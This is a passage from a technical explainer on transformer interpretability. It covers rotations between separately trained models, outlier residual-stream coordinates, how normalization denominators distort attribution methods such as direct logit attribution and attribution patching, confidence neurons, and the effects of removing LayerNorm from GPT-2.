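Theus and colleagues used this to test alignment. They blended the weights of separately trained models in varying proportions and measured the loss barrier, which is the largest amount by which a blended model's loss exceeds the average of the two original models' losses, weighted in the same proportions. Before blending, they transformed one model without changing its function by applying a single orthogonal matrix throughout the residual stream and reordering the MLP neurons and attention heads. In "weight matching", they found the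 orthogonal matrix by solving the Procrustes problem on the weights instead of the activations. In "learned matching", they started from that solution and trained the alignment to lower the blended models' loss.

| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2-style model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
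| Learned matching, reorderings only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, orthogonal matrix | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

With the orthogonal matrix, the barrier disappeared for the vision models, which classify small images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and fell by about 90% for the language model. Reordering the stream's coordinates was not enough, which suggests that the models use different mixtures of the axes. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to reordering because it doesn't allow sign flips. Even if features lay exactly along the axes, the same feature could point in the positive direction in one model and the negative direction in the other.

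Aligned weights can still differ when the barrier is low. In McCann's toy models with shared embeddings, even the best alignment left a mean squared difference of 0.26 to 0.30 in the worst-matching weight matrix, against a target of 0.001. The effects of removing individual components also correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between models. Blocks that divide the computation differently can produce similar activations.

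### A random rotation with a few special axes

Two models can have outlier coordinates and still differ by a rotation R that is random in most dimensions. If the outliers serve the same purpose in both models, R has to map one model's outlier axes to the other's, but it can rotate the remaining dimensions in any way. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) reports only four outlier coordinates across all fine-tuned versions of Pythia-70m. Fixing where four of 512 axes go leaves 98% of a rotation's parameters free.

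McCann's tests would barely detect whether R matches the four outlier coordinates in one model to those in the other. If the outliers sit at different coordinates in each model, matching them adds nothing to R's trace and lowers R's distance to the nearest reordering of coordinates by only about 0.1. Checking R's entries for the outlier coordinates directly would be more informative.

The trace may reveal special axes in the toy models. In the group with independent embeddings, the smallest distance, 10.80, implies a trace of 5.7, while a random rotation would rarely have a trace above 2 or 3. All these models encode position with the same six fixed signals. If the signals occupy the same six coordinates in every model, those coordinates would add about 6 to the trace.

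A weaker preference also seems to extend beyond the largest outliers. De Varda and colleagues' matching test slightly favoured the original axes over random ones, even though it excluded the first token, where the most extreme activations usually occur. In pairs of Pythia models, the original axes' advantage in correlation grew from 0.003 at initialization, which was not statistically significant, to 0.014 at the end of training. Most of the increase came after step 30,000 of 143,000. Training therefore produces most of the preference, as expected if it comes from the optimizer. The test can match any coordinate in one model with any coordinate in the other, so it doesn't show that coordinates with the same index have the same role in both models.

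### Do outliers return at the same index?

Separately trained models mostly don't differ by a rotation. The table combines results from McClendon and colleagues with results from *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022).

| Models | What differed | Outlier coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m, three runs | random seed | 357, 130, 966 / 110, 345, 27 / 424, 584, 216 |
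| 51-million-parameter model, two runs | random seed | 207, 399, 308 / 263, 114, 399 |
| BERT-base, original and a later reproduction | separate training run | 308, 381 / 218, 674 |
| BERT-medium, three runs | training text only | 281, 378 / 378 / 353, 362 |

The one overlap between seeds, at coordinate 399, would occur by chance in about 2% of such pairs, so it is at most weak evidence that some indices are favoured. The number of outliers can also differ between training runs. *BERT Busters* (2021) describes a retrained BERT-medium with one outlier coordinate where the published model had two.

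The BERT-medium runs in the table all started from the same initial weights. Two of them, which differed only in how often a separator marker appeared in the text, both developed an outlier at coordinate 378. The chance of such a match is about 0.4% if the positions are independent, so the initial weights probably influence which coordinate becomes an outlier. They don't fully determine it, because the third run, in which Puccetti and colleagues replaced many common words with rare ones, had different outliers.

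Outlier dimensions keep the same indices when one model is derived from another. GPT-2's top three outliers stayed the same through fine-tuning, and DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT, had the same four most common outliers as BERT.

### How to report a direction

An analyst can therefore compare coordinate 357 in a model and its fine-tuned version, but not in two models trained from scratch. Even within a single run, early and late checkpoints may need aligning. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70m run, McCann measured a rotation at distance 16.81 from the identity, about half the distance for separate runs. An autoencoder trained on one checkpoint had an explained variance of −0.86 on the other before rotation and 0.73 after.

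A direction v is more informative when the analyst reports it with the weights that read it. If w is a row of a matrix that reads from the residual stream, with any gain folded in, rotating the model changes the coordinates of both v and w but not their product wv, which is the effect of v through w. A claim such as "this direction raises the score for Paris" therefore stays true in every rotated copy of the model, unlike a claim that the direction lies along coordinate 357. Guda's LessWrong post defines a reference direction in this way, as the row of the unembedding matrix for the token the model predicts. To find the same direction in a separately trained model, an analyst can start from the corresponding weights there, or fit a rotation and then test the rotated direction against the unrotated one and a random one.

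## How do analysts trace computation through the denominator?

Analysts usually trace computation through a normalization layer by treating its denominator as a constant, fixed at the value it took on the input they are studying. Otherwise they can't divide the layer's output into separate contributions. The residual stream is a sum, x = c₁ + c₂ + ..., of the embedding and the outputs of earlier blocks. After folding, the next block receives

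r(x) = c₁/s + c₂/s + ...,  where s = √( ‖x‖²/d + ε ).

Each term depends on every component, not just its own, because they all affect s. A change in c₁, for example, also changes c₂/s. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that each component therefore affects almost every later one through the scale.

### The derivative of the division

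With ε = 0, coordinate i of the output is √d·xᵢ/‖x‖. The derivative of ‖x‖ with respect to xⱼ is xⱼ/‖x‖, so the quotient rule gives

∂r(x)ᵢ/∂xⱼ = √d ( δᵢⱼ/‖x‖ − xᵢxⱼ/‖x‖³ ),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Written as a matrix, this is the Jacobian of RMSNorm without gains:

J(x) = (√d/‖x‖) ( I − xxᵀ/‖x‖² ).

The matrix in parentheses is a projection that removes the component along x. A small change perpendicular to x is therefore scaled by √d/‖x‖, just as it would be if the denominator were constant. A small change along x has no effect, since J(x)x = 0, because RMSNorm is invariant to rescaling.

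For LayerNorm, the Jacobian is (√d/‖Mx‖)(M − Mx(Mx)ᵀ/‖Mx‖²). It sends two directions to zero, the all-ones direction and the direction of the centred vector Mx.

Because of the terms −xᵢxⱼ, a small change in one coordinate generally affects all the others. This coupling doesn't give the stream preferred axes, because rotating the stream by Q turns the Jacobian into QJ(x)Qᵀ, and the Jacobian removes the direction of the stream itself, which differs from token to token.

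### A worked example

Suppose one component writes (3, 0) to the stream and another writes (0, 4), so the stream is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). (This example leaves out RMSNorm's constant factor of √2.) There are at least three reasonable ways to calculate how much each component contributed:

| Component | Frozen scale | Gradient times component | Original output minus output after removal |
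|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0.6, 0) | (0.384, −0.288) | (0.6, −0.2) |
| (0, 4) | (0, 0.8) | (−0.384, 0.288) | (−0.4, 0.8) |
| Sum | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.6) |

The frozen-scale column shows each component divided by the recorded length, 5. The gradient column shows each component multiplied by the Jacobian. The last column shows (0.6, 0.8) minus the result of deleting the component and normalizing what is left.

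With the scale frozen, (3, 0) contributes nothing to the second coordinate. But deleting (3, 0) leaves (0, 4), which normalizes to (0, 1), so the second coordinate rises from 0.8 to 1. The first component had reduced it by making the vector longer. The gradient has the right sign for this effect but overestimates its size.

Only the frozen-scale contributions add up to the actual output. The gradient contributions always sum to zero, because J(x)x = 0. The removal contributions have no fixed sum, because the effect of deleting one component depends on which others remain.

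Freezing the scale at the value recorded on an input leaves the model's output on that input unchanged. Some researchers also use "freezing" to mean replacing the denominator with one average for all tokens, which changes the model. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) reports that the residual stream's standard deviation varies little between forward passes, except at the first token and at end-of-text markers, where it tends to be much larger. A scale recorded on one prompt may therefore be roughly right for another, but reusing it at those positions is riskier.

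### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution divides a token's logit among the components that wrote to the stream. If w is the token's row of the unembedding, with the final gain folded in, the logit is

w·r(x) = w·c₁/s + w·c₂/s + ...,

plus any bias. The analyst records s once and reads off each term. For LayerNorm, one also subtracts the mean from each component.

When analysts split the residual stream into parts, they must divide every part by the scale of the whole stream. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which divides a vision-language model's logits among image tokens, describes RMSNorm as a linear operation and writes it as applied to each part separately. This is correct only if all the parts share one frozen scale. For example, (3, 0) and (0, 4) sum to (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing both parts by 5 gives vectors that sum to the correct result, (0.6, 0.8), while dividing each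 by its own length gives vectors that sum to (1, 1).

To find the direct effect of removing a component c, one subtracts it from the final stream and normalizes again. With s′ for the new scale, the logit falls by

w·c/s − (s/s′ − 1) · w·(x − c)/s.

The first term is the direct logit attribution. The second is the gap between the two methods. It equals the contribution of everything else, computed with the frozen scale, times the fractional increase caused by the new scale, s/s′ − 1. In the worked example, everything else contributes 0.8 to the second coordinate and s/s′ is 5/4, so the gap is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

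The formula shows that a small change in scale can greatly alter the effect of deleting a small component. Suppose an attention head adds 0.1 to a logit of 15, and deleting it makes the stream 1% shorter. The remaining 14.9 then grows by about 0.15, so the logit rises by about 0.05. Direct logit attribution would predict a fall of 0.1, which has the wrong sign. Such cases may help explain why the average error that Baroni and colleagues measured in GPT-2 Small was about half the size of the effect.

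Comparing two tokens often reduces the problem, because the change of scale multiplies all the remaining logits by the same factor. If a rival token has a logit of 14 and the head adds nothing to it, deleting the head changes the difference between the two logits by 0.1 − 0.009 = 0.091, close to the 0.1 obtained with the scale frozen. These two answers would still differ greatly if the rest of the model strongly favoured one of the tokens.

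How much the scale changes depends on the component's length and direction. If a = ‖c‖/‖x‖ and φ is the angle between c and x, then

‖x − c‖²/‖x‖² = 1 − 2a cos φ + a².

Deleting a component a tenth as long as the residual stream vector shortens the vector by 10% if the component points in the same direction, and lengthens it by about 0.5% if the two are perpendicular.

In models that normalize a block's output, such as OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, dividing an attention block's contribution among its heads also requires freezing the scale of that output norm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) checks the division by computing the ratio of the heads' summed contributions to the whole. The ratio was 3.05 without the output norm's gain and recorded scale, and 0.9999 with them. In Llama 3.1, which has no output norm, it was 1.0008 with no correction. This test is useful for finding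 bookkeeping errors, but it can't show whether a contribution predicts the effect of removal, because frozen contributions add up to the whole even when they differ greatly from that effect.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching is a more direct way to test what a component does. The analyst runs a model on two similar prompts, then runs it again on one of them with a single activation copied from the other. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should end with "Mary", and a corrupted version in which Mary gives the bag. If copying one head's output from the original run into the corrupted run moves the prediction back towards "Mary", that output carries relevant information.

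Each patch requires its own forward pass. Attribution patching approximates all the patches at once by assuming that the model responds linearly:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient,

where the gradient of the chosen score, such as the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", comes from the corrupted run. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. Nanda estimates that it would be about 30,000 times faster for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

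In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that the approximation worked well for the outputs of heads and most layers, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP block. He attributes much of the error on the residual stream to LayerNorm. The gradient-based approximation assigns no effect to any change along the stream's current direction. This hardly matters for a single head, whose output is usually nearly perpendicular to the stream, but replacing the whole stream can be a large change with a substantial component along the old direction.

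The error from the final normalization alone is easy to calculate. Suppose a patch replaces the final stream x with a vector y of the same length, at an angle θ to x, and that this flips a logit difference from −m to m. The true change is 2m. Since J(x)x = 0, the gradient estimate is

w·J(x)(y − x) = w·J(x)y = w·r(y) − cos θ · w·r(x) = (1 + cos θ) m,

where w is now the difference between the two tokens' unembedding rows. At 60° the estimate is 1.5m, or three quarters of the true value, and at 90° it is half. Freezing the scale would give exactly 2m here, because x and y have the same length.

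Nanda suggests freezing the scale as a possible remedy. TransformerLens users can do this by replacing each layer's denominator (`hook_scale`) with a stored copy so that no gradient flows through it. Nanda considers this principled if the model doesn't use LayerNorm itself for computation, but badly wrong if it does.

However, Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. They repeated the comparison on 480 prompts of the same kind, patching the residual stream in GPT-2 Small and in a version fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. Most of the error therefore probably comes from other nonlinear steps, such as the attention softmax and the MLP activation functions.

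### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use frozen denominators to draw a map of how a model reached its output on one prompt. They studied an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. First they trained a "cross-layer transcoder", a network that reproduces the MLP outputs from a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then built a local replacement model for each prompt:

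1. They put the transcoder's features in place of the MLP neurons.
2. They added back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as a fixed error term.
3. They fixed the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at the values recorded in the original model.

On that prompt, the replacement model's activations and logits exactly match the original's. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own activation functions. If a source feature s has activation aₛ, its direct effect on a later feature t is therefore

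A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t),

where w(s → t) adds up the paths between them through attention heads and the residual stream. The edges leading into a feature sum exactly to its input before the activation function. To compute them, Ameisen and colleagues run a backward pass with "stop-gradients", which treat the fixed quantities as constants.

Without this step, the sum would fail in the same way as the gradient column in the worked example. But the step also leaves the graph with no edges for effects that pass through the denominator. In the earlier example, where a small gain shrinks an outlier of size 30 almost to zero, the outlier contributes only 0.06 to the next block with the denominator frozen, yet deleting it would roughly triple every other coordinate the block receives.

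Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by deleting features and recording how later features responded. Across 20 prompts, the graph's predicted influence and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the effects, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes are right.

One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew over later layers. The sizes of the changes could become badly wrong even where their directions still agreed fairly well. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing denominators are one reason.

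A large perturbation shows why this is plausible. Adding (30, 0) to the stream (3, 4) gives (33, 4). A live normalization layer turns that into (0.99, 0.12), which has length 1 like any other output. With the denominator still fixed at 5, the next block receives (6.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but is over six times as long. Later blocks then respond to an input far larger than they would normally get.

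### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods, starts with a model's output score and passes it backward through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs according to their contributions. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that a common method, gradient × input, fails this requirement at LayerNorm. It assigns input coordinate xᵢ the relevance

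R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ,

where f is the output score. For LayerNorm without its gain and bias, they proved that

total relevance of inputs = ( ε/(ε + Var[x]) ) · total relevance of outputs.

If ε is 10⁻⁶ and the variance is 1, only about a millionth of the total remains. Without ε, nothing would remain, because the identity J(x)x = 0 would hold exactly. Individual scores needn't be small, but the positive and negative ones cancel, as in the gradient column of the worked example. In a pre-norm model, every path to the logits passes through the final normalization, so the scores of the final stream's coordinates sum to nearly zero regardless of the logit.

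Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating the denominator as a constant while still propagating relevance through the mean subtraction. In code, this means calling `detach()` on the standard deviation, so that no gradient flows through it, and then computing gradient × input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same equivalence and notes that a similar rule applies to RMSNorm. At a model's last normalization layer, the rule gives the same contributions as direct logit attribution.

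Ali and colleagues tested the rule by replacing every token of a text with a blank, then restoring the tokens from the highest score to the lowest while they tracked the probability of the correct class. A higher area under this curve means that the method ranked the influential tokens first. IMDB and SST-2 are collections of film reviews, and the last column is for classifying emotions in tweets:

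| Treated as constant | IMDB | SST-2 | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (gradient × input) | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 |
| Attention weights | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| LayerNorm denominator | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 |

Freezing the LayerNorm denominator accounted for most of the improvement and helped on all nine datasets tested. Because the test restores tokens and reruns the model, the result shows that frozen contributions can predict the effect of an intervention better than the exact gradient does. Restoring a word changes the input too much for the gradient, which is accurate only for very small changes.

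Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, use an identity rule for the division, so each coordinate keeps the relevance it receives. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts this rule for both LayerNorm and RMSNorm. For RMSNorm, the rule is the same as freezing the scale. Output coordinate i is then xᵢ divided by a constant, so all its relevance goes back to xᵢ.

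Ali and colleagues' method holds the attention weights fixed, while Achtibat and colleagues' method also propagates relevance through the softmax and the query–key product. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one input is removed. In a purely linear network, relevance and leave-one-out scores are identical. In BERT models trained on film reviews, Ali and colleagues' scores correlated better with leave-one-out, especially when their method replaced the other in the middle and late layers. The experiments varied the treatment of attention, so they don't show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from frozen denominators.

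More recent refinements also treat the normalization denominator as constant. *RelP* (2025) uses the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from relevance propagation. Its constant denominator is in effect the remedy Nanda suggested. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses RelP to estimate how edits to a model's reasoning change its later output, and it stops gradients through the RMSNorm denominator while keeping the learned gains. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists DAVE, also from 2026, among the methods that hold LayerNorm's statistics fixed. *Revisiting LRP* changes how relevance reaches the positional encodings.

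Relevance scores for individual coordinates of the residual stream depend on the choice of axes. For example, suppose the stream vector is (3, 4) and the scaling is frozen. The two stream coordinates then get scores of 0 and 0.8 for the second normalized coordinate. After rotating the model by 45°, the scores for the same output are 0.1 and 0.7. The total is still 0.8. The score of a whole token or attention head is also the same in every rotated copy of the model.

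### Share or effect

The methods give different numbers partly because they answer different questions:

| Question | Calculation | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the actual output did this component supply? | divide its contribution by the recorded scale | fixed |
| What would a very small change do? | multiply the change by the exact gradient | responds linearly |
| What is the direct effect of removing it? | subtract it from the final stream and normalize again | recomputed once |
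| What is the total effect of removing it? | delete it and rerun the rest of the model | recomputed at every later layer |

A claim that a head "contributes 0.1 to the logit" describes its direct effect, which doesn't establish that the model needs the head. Even when the direct effect is exact, the total effect of removing the head can differ because later components may compensate for the loss. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation across several model families when they deleted individual attention heads. It was usually incomplete and varied from prompt to prompt, and sometimes it more than made up for the deleted head.

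At the final layer, an analyst can check a frozen contribution without rerunning any block. The analyst subtracts the component from the stored stream, normalizes again, and compares the result with the frozen estimate. The check matters most for components that have a large norm or point along the stream, and for outlier coordinates. It also matters when a component's own contribution is small compared with the rest of the logit.

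Nanda recommends using attribution patching's estimates to choose candidates, then testing the highest-ranked ones with real activation patches. This catches components that only appeared important, but it doesn't find important components that the gradient-based estimates missed. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that cause such misses, modified the method to reduce them, and provided a way to bound the probability that any remain.

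An analyst can measure how much of the effect of removing a component passes through the denominators by deleting the component and running the rest of the model twice. The denominators change freely in one run and are fixed at their values from the original run in the other. In the worked example, deleting (3, 0) gives (0, 1) when the denominator changes and (0, 0.8) when it is fixed, so the difference of 0.2 comes entirely from the change of scale. In a full model, the difference also includes how later blocks respond to that change.

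## Does the model use the denominator to compute?

Language models use the denominator to compute in at least one case. A few neurons in the last MLP block make a prediction less confident by lengthening the final residual-stream vector, and freezing the normalization scale removes most of their effect. Normalization can also compute nonlinear functions by itself, though the evidence comes from proofs and small networks.

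### How confidence neurons work

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, call these entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the output distribution, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. Other researchers call them confidence neurons. A neuron with activation n adds n·w to the residual stream, where w is its vector of output weights. In a confidence neuron, w is unusually long, but adding n·w changes all the logits by nearly the same amount, which barely affects the probabilities. This is puzzling because weight decay shrinks large weights unless they lower the loss.

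The explanation lies in the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2 Small, it converts 768 coordinates into 50,257 logits, so it could make use of every direction in the stream. But when Stolfo and colleagues computed its singular values, which measure how strongly it amplifies each of 768 perpendicular directions, the values dropped to almost zero at about the 755th. Roughly a dozen directions therefore have almost no effect on the logits. Confidence neurons write almost exclusively to these directions, and they affect the output in four steps:

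1. The neuron adds a vector that the unembedding almost ignores.
2. This vector makes the final stream longer.
3. The last normalization layer divides the whole stream by a larger number, which shrinks everything else in it.
4. The logits move closer together, so softmax gives a flatter distribution.

For example, suppose the final stream is (3, 0) and three tokens have the unembedding rows (5, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 0), which ignore the second coordinate. A neuron then adds (0, 4). (This example divides by the length and omits constant factors.)

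| | Normalized stream | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | (1, 0) | 5, 3, 0 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.01 |
| With the neuron | (0.6, 0.8) | 3, 1.8, 0 | 0.74, 0.22, 0.04 |

The order of the tokens stays the same. The logits shrink to 0.6 times their former size, by the same formula as an outlier coordinate shrinks the others. (LayerNorm's bias also adds a fixed amount to each logit, which the scale doesn't affect.)

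The all-ones direction couldn't play this role in a LayerNorm model, because LayerNorm removes it before computing the denominator.

### Holding the scale fixed

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, first with the final denominator free to change and then with it fixed at its original value. If T is the average size of the change in the first case and D is the average size in the second, then 1 − D/T estimates the share of the neuron's effect that passes through the denominator.

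In GPT-2 Small, fixing the denominator removed much of the effect of six confidence neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons from the last MLP block. The share of the confidence neurons' effect that passed through the denominator was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, and 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models tested. The mechanism needs only the division, so it also works with Llama 2's RMSNorm.

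These neurons seem to act as a hedge. Neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last block slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right, but prevents very high losses when a confident prediction is wrong. In one text, the model incorrectly gave "otherapy" a high probability of following "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the loss.

The neuron is also active in repeated text, where attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence and predict the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first half, the entropy of predictions in the second half fell by up to 70%. The drop was up to 20% in naturally occurring repetitions. Forcing one induction head to attend only to the first token reduced the neuron's activation from about 9 to about 4,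 so the head helps activate the neuron.

A change of scale can also affect the output without serving any purpose. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the final denominator alone may account for 30% of the compensation they observed after deleting attention heads. They replaced the output of one Pythia-160M head with its output on unrelated text, then looked at the 2% of tokens whose logits the head had contributed to most. The denominator shrank on 91% of these tokens, as expected if the head's output had pointed partly in the direction of the residual stream, and this amplified the remaining logits. Confidence neurons are better evidence that models use the scale, because training keeps their large weights even though those weights do little besides change the scale. Baroni and colleagues also found that these neurons have no effect in a model without LayerNorm.

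### Confidence neurons in later models

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found neurons that write to the same kind of ignored directions in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-1.5. They gave the models false statements such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese" and asked them to complete the same sentence. Setting 12 such neurons in Phi-1.5 to their average activations made the model copy the false statement slightly more often. Of the answers that had matched neither the statement nor the model's own knowledge, 2.5% switched to the statement, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Of those that had matched the model's knowledge, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random sets.

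The scale can't explain all of these switches. Tighidet and colleagues always took the most likely token, and multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which token that is. In Llama-3-8B, whose RMSNorm has no bias, any switch must come from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits. That model's confidence neurons also have smaller output weights than its other neurons, which makes them less suited to lengthening the residual stream vector. So it is uncertain how much Llama 3 relies on the mechanism found in Llama 2.

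*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether confidence neurons explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. The two kinds of model had largely the same confidence neurons, with very similar weights, and the paper concludes that the neurons can't explain the difference. But the comparison covers only weights, and further training could still change how strongly the neurons activate.

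### Nonlinear functions from division alone

Confidence neurons use the division to rescale a result that the model has already computed. The division can also produce new results, because it is nonlinear. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, show this with the exclusive-or problem, which is to separate the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0). A linear function plus a constant can't do it, because the sum of its values at the first pair of points always equals the sum at the second pair. Their solution adds a single normalization:

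1. Map the input (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, ½).
2. Divide by the length.
3. Keep the second coordinate.

| Input | After step 1 | After step 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) or (1, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.5) | (0.82, 0.58) | 0.58 |
| (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.5) | (−0.82, 0.58) | 0.58 |

The second coordinate is ½ for every input until the division, which makes it vary with the input because the first coordinate changes the denominator. LayerNorm can do the same with one extra coordinate, which makes up for the direction it removes by subtracting the mean.

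Ni and colleagues extend this to any classification problem by showing that a network of linear maps and LayerNorms, with only three neurons in each layer, can assign any labels to m points if its depth grows in proportion to m. They also prove that L LayerNorms can label some set of L + 2 points in every possible way. For the 65 normalization layers of Llama-2-7B, that would guarantee only 67 points, so these results are more useful for understanding what normalization can do in principle than for explaining what large models do.

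*Re-Examining LayerNorm* (Winsor, 2022) describes two basic operations that normalization makes possible, stretching and folding. Stretching normalizes (tx, 1), which gives a first coordinate of tx/√(t²x² + 1). For large t, this is close to −1 or 1, depending on the sign of x. Folding adds 2 to the first coordinate of a point (x, y) on the unit circle, then normalizes. The new first coordinate is 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1, and about 0.89 for x = 0, so it depends roughly on the absolute value of x. Winsor trained networks three neurons wide, with normalization as their only nonlinear step, and they learned to separate two interleaved spirals.

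Theorists have found a use for the division in attention too. An attention head that averages over i tokens produces quantities divided by i, which makes it hard to compare them between positions. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, remove the unknown i by normalizing

(x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i),

which gives (x, 1, −x, −1)/√(2x² + 2) whatever i is. The inner product of two such vectors, for numbers q and k, is

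(qk + 1) / √( (q² + 1)(k² + 1) ),

which equals 1 only when q = k. An attention head can therefore find an exact match. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) still relies on this construction in its proofs. It would be fragile in a real model, because the inner product for 99 and 100 falls short of 1 by only about 5 × 10⁻⁹, and 16-bit half precision can't represent a difference that small near 1.

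### Interference between subspaces

The same coupling is a problem for a model that wants its features to stay separate. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, consider a stream that is a sum of parts, such as a token's position and its type, each in its own subspace. A head that needs only the position can use weights that project out everything else, but after normalization it receives

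x_pos / ‖x_pos + x_type + ...‖,

which still depends on the type.

Suppose a head should attend to the token with the largest position signal. Token A has a position signal of 1 and a perpendicular type vector of length 1. Token B has a position signal of 0.9 and a perpendicular type vector of length 0.5. Dividing each token's full vector by its length changes the position signals to 0.71 for A and 0.87 for B, so the head attends to B instead of A.

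Menary and colleagues prove that if the parts can vary independently, interference disappears only when each part has a constant length and the subspaces are perpendicular. To see why, change one part from a to a′ while another part, b, stays the same. The squared length of the stream changes by

‖a′‖² − ‖a‖² + 2(a′ − a)·b.

This must be zero for every b. The last term therefore can't depend on b, so the subspaces must be perpendicular, and a and a′ must then have the same length. Each part lies on its own sphere and so loses one degree of freedom.

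A large constant component would reduce the interference without meeting this condition. If both tokens in the example also had a perpendicular component of length 10, the normalized position signals would be 0.099 for A and 0.090 for B, which puts them in the right order. Outlier coordinates that have nearly the same value on every token could have this effect, but these experiments don't test whether they do.

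To find out how closely a trained model meets the condition, Menary and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition problems. For each head, they compared the lengths of the vectors it attended to with the median length, and 90% were within 20% of it. They did not observe interference directly. Instead, they added random noise to the lengths of the queries, keys and values:

- Noise of 1% in every layer reduced accuracy by about 10% or more, mostly through heads that spread their attention over several tokens.
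- Heads that put nearly all their attention on one token were more robust. It took 11% noise for 1% of these attention patterns to switch to a different token, or 7.5% and 5.5% in two variants of the model.

Real interference may do less damage than independent noise, since training can adapt to interference that occurs regularly in the data. One result even suggests that interference can help. Menary and colleagues also trained a model that removes the interference by normalizing the queries, keys and values after the projection. It was about as accurate as the model with interference on familiar problems (91.0% compared with 91.4%), but less accurate on the hardest unfamiliar ones (46.8% compared with 66.7%).

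Some current models remove part of the interference. In Qwen3, the extra normalization of queries and keys cancels the shared denominator's effect on the attention scores, except through ε. The denominator still affects the values and the MLP's input.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports that residual-stream vector lengths fall within a narrow range in Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. This narrow range should keep interference small on typical tokens.

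### Coupling without axes

All these effects act through the vector's length, so none depends on the choice of axes. In a rotated model, the confidence neurons' output weights rotate together with the directions that the unembedding ignores, so the neurons work exactly as before. Rotation also maps perpendicular spheres to perpendicular spheres. A model could therefore rely heavily on the denominator to compute without having a privileged basis.

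No fixed basis makes the coordinates independent under RMSNorm. Its Jacobian couples them unless one of the axes points along the residual stream vector, whose direction differs from token to token. Even if a feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, its size after normalization depends on the norm of the rest of the stream.

Dropout acts on individual coordinates, so the choice of axes might still influence which directions the unembedding ignores. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The unembedding of the version with dropout had lower singular values, especially the smallest ten or so, which means it ignores the corresponding directions more strongly. They suggest that dropout encourages a model to store information redundantly across coordinates. They compared only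 one pair of models and did not test whether the ignored directions line up with the axes.

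## What happens when LayerNorm is removed from a trained model?

GPT-2 can work without LayerNorm if researchers remove it gradually while continuing to train the model. The resulting models predict ordinary web text almost as well as the originals, but their internal computations differ, and the largest one fails badly on a few unusual texts. Heimersheim first removed it this way in 2024 from GPT-2 Small, and Baroni and colleagues extended the work in 2025 to all four sizes of GPT-2.

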